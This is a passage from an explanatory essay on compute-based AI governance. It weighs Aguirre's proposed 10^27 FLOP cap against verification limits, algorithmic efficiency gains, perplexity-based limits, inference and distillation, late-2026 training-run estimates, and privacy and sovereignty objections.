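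This also limits how unobtrusive the checks can be. Aguirre suggests that inspectors might need only usage data from the chips, not access to models or training data. That could be enough to enforce a speed limit or count a cluster's operations, but tracing a model's ancestry requires information about its code and data. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare the code, data and model weights, and that inspectors examine them inside secure systems that release little more than the result.

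### Inference, and states that do not cooperate

Aguirre eventually wants every AI output to carry an attested FLOP total and speed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classes 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference as deployable, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. "Deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, count the tokens in each request, but a regulator would have to trust the company's own count. The mechanism closest to Aguirre's proposal, a signed hardware certificate for each output, is one of the two that need research, which on Ansari's scale means it is roughly five to ten years away. Aguirre also wants energy and cost estimates for each output, and Ansari classes monitoring of these as speculative.

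The results are worse when a highly capable state runs the model. In that case, Ansari judged three of the 20 inference mechanisms partially protective and the other 17 inadequate, mainly because they depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a state can run models on its own computers.

Ansari's study of hardware similarly found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari argues that treaty members do not need tamper-proof chips, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Domestic regulators could start with the records that cloud companies already keep of each customer's chip-hours, though these do not cover companies that own their chips. The only treaty verification method that Ansari rated as ready to use was physical inspection, which is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a data centre continuously.

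## What are the main objections to basing limits on compute?

Most published criticism concerns compute rules in general, not Aguirre's essay. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is an exception. It compared Aguirre's plan with seven others and found nothing in it for detecting hidden data centres. The general objections also apply to his plan, and he raises several of them himself.

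### Compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators want to prevent harm, but a compute limit only restricts the size of a calculation. A narrow model that helps someone design a virus could need little compute, while a far larger model might be harmless. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, developed this objection in 2024. In passages that Ansari quotes, she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that risk does not rise steadily with training compute, partly because a model's abilities also depend on how people use it after training.

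Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some support well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to risk. Defenders mostly see thresholds as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls them "one tool among many". The usual reasons for starting with them, given in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), are that compute correlates with capability and is easier to measure than other inputs. Some mistakes are acceptable in a first filter, because if it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for an evaluation it didn't need.

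Mistakes do more harm under a cap than under a reporting requirement, because a cap would ban a model however safe it seemed. The argument for using compute as a first filter therefore supports Aguirre's reporting requirement but not his cap.

Aguirre accepts much of Hooker's premise. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and leaves dangerous smaller systems to liability and the safety tiers. He suggests, for example, that an expert virology model should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. His case for the cap depends on a more limited claim. He told Clearer Thinking that he finds it hard to imagine "arbitrarily powerful AI systems without scaling up the compute much higher". If he is right, the cap would still stop superintelligence, though it might also ban some harmless models. It would fail in its main purpose if someone could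 build superintelligence with less than 10^27 FLOP.

### Better algorithms

That failure becomes more likely each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Estimates of the pace vary widely. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 a year, which comes from image recognition. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts the yearly factor at roughly 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

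Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. Then t years after the essay, a training run of 10^27 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^27 × g^t FLOP in March 2025. The cap effectively becomes ten times looser every 1/log10(g) years.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the cap to loosen tenfold | March 2025 equivalent of 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 3.4 × 10^27 |
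| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 7 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cap would have loosened more than threefold since Aguirre proposed it.

Aguirre concedes that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long if the image-recognition trend held for the most capable systems. In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, a page on the essay's companion website, he writes that compute-based rules "won't work forever". He answers that regulators can lower the cap and that the plan would meanwhile gain time.

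If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. Because Aguirre's main text applies the cap to outputs, each reduction could make it illegal to run models that were legal when they were trained. Regulators could exempt older models, which would weaken the plan only a little because an older model gets less ability from each FLOP than a new one.

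Hidden data centres are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but less than four months to perform 10^26. A secret cluster that is unlikely to exceed the present cap could therefore exceed a lower one. Such clusters are possible because researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. Aguirre relies on tracking chips as they are made and sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think that could work for new chips, but it would not find the ones that are already missing.

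Better algorithms may also let developers spread training across many small sites, which would make Aguirre's approved lists of chips less effective. Ansari describes startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and one project whose computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether these methods can produce a leading model.

Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Aguirre's cap can delay progress, but the length of the delay depends on research that none of his four measures restricts. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

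### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI has proposed a measure that better algorithms cannot loosen in the same way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare models by how well they predict text. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th token in a text of N tokens, its loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as it would be of a coin toss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone.

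A limit based on loss would give an efficient developer no extra room, because more compute and better algorithms both reduce the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who for this reason thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute".

The measure has also detected a change that a fixed FLOP limit would miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of the acceleration, so these figures do not isolate algorithmic progress.

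Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If one model splits a word into two tokens and another treats it as one, the first model's loss per token can be half the second's even when both predict the word equally well. Developers would need a common unit, such as loss per character.

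Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model after pre-training and does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and feedback. Aguirre's compute count includes that stage but does not account for better algorithms. A limit that used both measures would leave fewer gaps than either alone.

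### Inference and distillation

If rules count only training compute, developers can make a model more capable without crossing a threshold. Ansari lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning an existing model, using one model to train another, enlarging a model after its initial training, and running the finished model for longer. Aguirre's causal graph includes the computation for all four. This is the main advantage of his count over existing rules, and the advantage has grown. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that early regulation focused on pre-training, but that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have since become relatively more important.

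Even so, adding inference to the total does not mean giving it the right weight. In an illustration from Ansari, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model generates many answers or reasons for longer. Suppose this smaller model usually spends 10^15 FLOP on a reply, and its developer lets it spend 100,000 times as much. The reply now takes 10^20 FLOP, and its Output Compute is

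10^24 + 10^20 = 1.0001 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total compute has risen by one part in ten thousand. If the reply takes ten seconds, the system runs at 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's speed cap. Because Aguirre counts a FLOP of inference the same as a FLOP of training, the model could become much more capable while its total compute and speed stayed far below the limits.

Developers can gain only so much by adding inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase, and that overcoming such plateaus takes substantial research. The paper also finds serious problems with adding inference to a training threshold, since the total would depend partly on how people use the model. Aguirre accepts that consequence when he proposes regulating outputs.

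Aguirre's count also misses improvements that need little computation. Engineers can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools and a persistent memory. When people design these additions, the additions may make a system much more capable while barely changing its FLOP total.

### The cap and the AI systems of late 2026

Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was larger than any training run at the time. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In October the New York Times estimated that OpenAI had used nearly 10^27 calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. Parekh gives the figure as fifty million times the 18 quintillion calculations used for GPT-1, which is about 9 × 10^26.

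On these figures, neither model's own training run would exceed the cap. But GPT-6 Astra might already be illegal under Aguirre's wider count, because its training run was only about 10^26 FLOP below the cap. It would exceed the cap if its training data included the outputs of an earlier model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

The next generation of models will probably exceed the limit, however their compute is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a training run Anthropic has scheduled for January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

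A single data centre could have enough computing power to exceed both of Aguirre's caps by the end of 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee to manage more than 40 such runs a month by then. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so 40 runs come to 8 × 10^26 FLOP. At that monthly rate, Colossus 2 would reach Aguirre's training cap in under six weeks. Its average speed would be about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, three times his speed cap, so no single AI system could use the whole site under his limits.

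The cap looks much less strict when compared with the compute used to train Anthropic's models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by the company that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. On the company's figures, these models used at most a tenth of the cap and would also meet the training limit for Aguirre's safe harbour from strict liability. Some of them had advanced the state of the art. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models.

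Nesov replied that the statement covers most, but not all, of the models. He guesses that Anthropic's more powerful Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also thinks that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from a larger one, in which case Aguirre's count would also include the compute used to train the larger model.

Aguirre allowed for "a larger or smaller number" as people learned how capability grows with compute. Anthropic's figures support a smaller one, at least if the aim is to stop AI well before superintelligence. But a cap of 10^26 would prohibit many commercial products. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, written in April 2025, forecast that 81 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028. The cap will be much harder to impose if a government waits until those products have customers.

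### Privacy, chip makers and sovereignty

Aguirre admits that within a country his system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have much control over how people use computing power. Even supporters of compute governance worry about this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns against centralising control of such an important technology and proposes applying rules only to specialised AI chips. Ansari warns that oppressive governments could misuse registries of chip owners, and that large AI companies could bend the rules against academic and open-source competitors.

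Keep the Future Human reassures readers that only a few large companies would face requirements, that the monitoring software could be open to inspection, and that government control of hardware would be safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. The first reassurance will weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by about 30% a year. If that continued, the $5 million cluster that met his reporting threshold in 2025 would cost about $840,000 in 2030 and $140,000 in 2035, which many universities and small businesses could afford. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare them, but better algorithms would be a reason to lower it. Privacy would also remain a concern, since tracing a model's ancestry requires more than usage data.

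Chip makers have a commercial reason to resist. A chip that an outsider can switch off is less attractive to foreign buyers, and a thief who stole a governor's keys might be able to shut down a data centre. Aguirre expects limited opposition because AI hardware is a fairly small part of most suppliers' business. He names Nvidia as the main exception, but its cooperation would matter more than most because it designs the H100 and B200 chips he uses to explain his thresholds. He also argues that the industry would survive because smaller models would still need huge amounts of hardware under the caps.

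Countries that import chips may object more strongly than the companies that sell them. Ansari notes that remote switches would give a few chip-producing states, especially the United States, power over everyone else's computing. The IAEA, by contrast, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Aguirre's option of having several governors share control would help, as long as no single country could outvote the rest.

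The United States and China would also give up different things. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If Colossus 2 can reach the cap in six weeks, the Horinger site would need about a year and a half. The cap would therefore restrain American companies first and give Chinese developers time to catch up. China would have to accept foreign checks on its data centres. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to open military sites, or stockpile chips before a ban begins.

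Aguirre acknowledges that agreement is not close. He told Clearer Thinking that both governments currently believe they could control very powerful AI and that it would give them dominance. He thinks they must first be persuaded otherwise, after which a treaty would only need to assure each government that the other was not cheating. He cites as a precedent that no military has created an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although it is probably possible. The comparison is not very encouraging, because an army of clones would take decades to raise and earn nothing in the meantime, whereas each more capable AI model can bring in money as soon as it is finished.

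Aguirre also endorses a stricter proposal, *A Narrow Path*, which would channel all development of the most advanced AI through a single international organisation and rely on outright bans instead of graduated rules. This would remove the competition between companies that makes a cap hard to maintain, but he expects it to need even more political will than his own plan. Governments would have to agree on who runs the organisation and persuade their leading AI companies to hand over their most valuable work.
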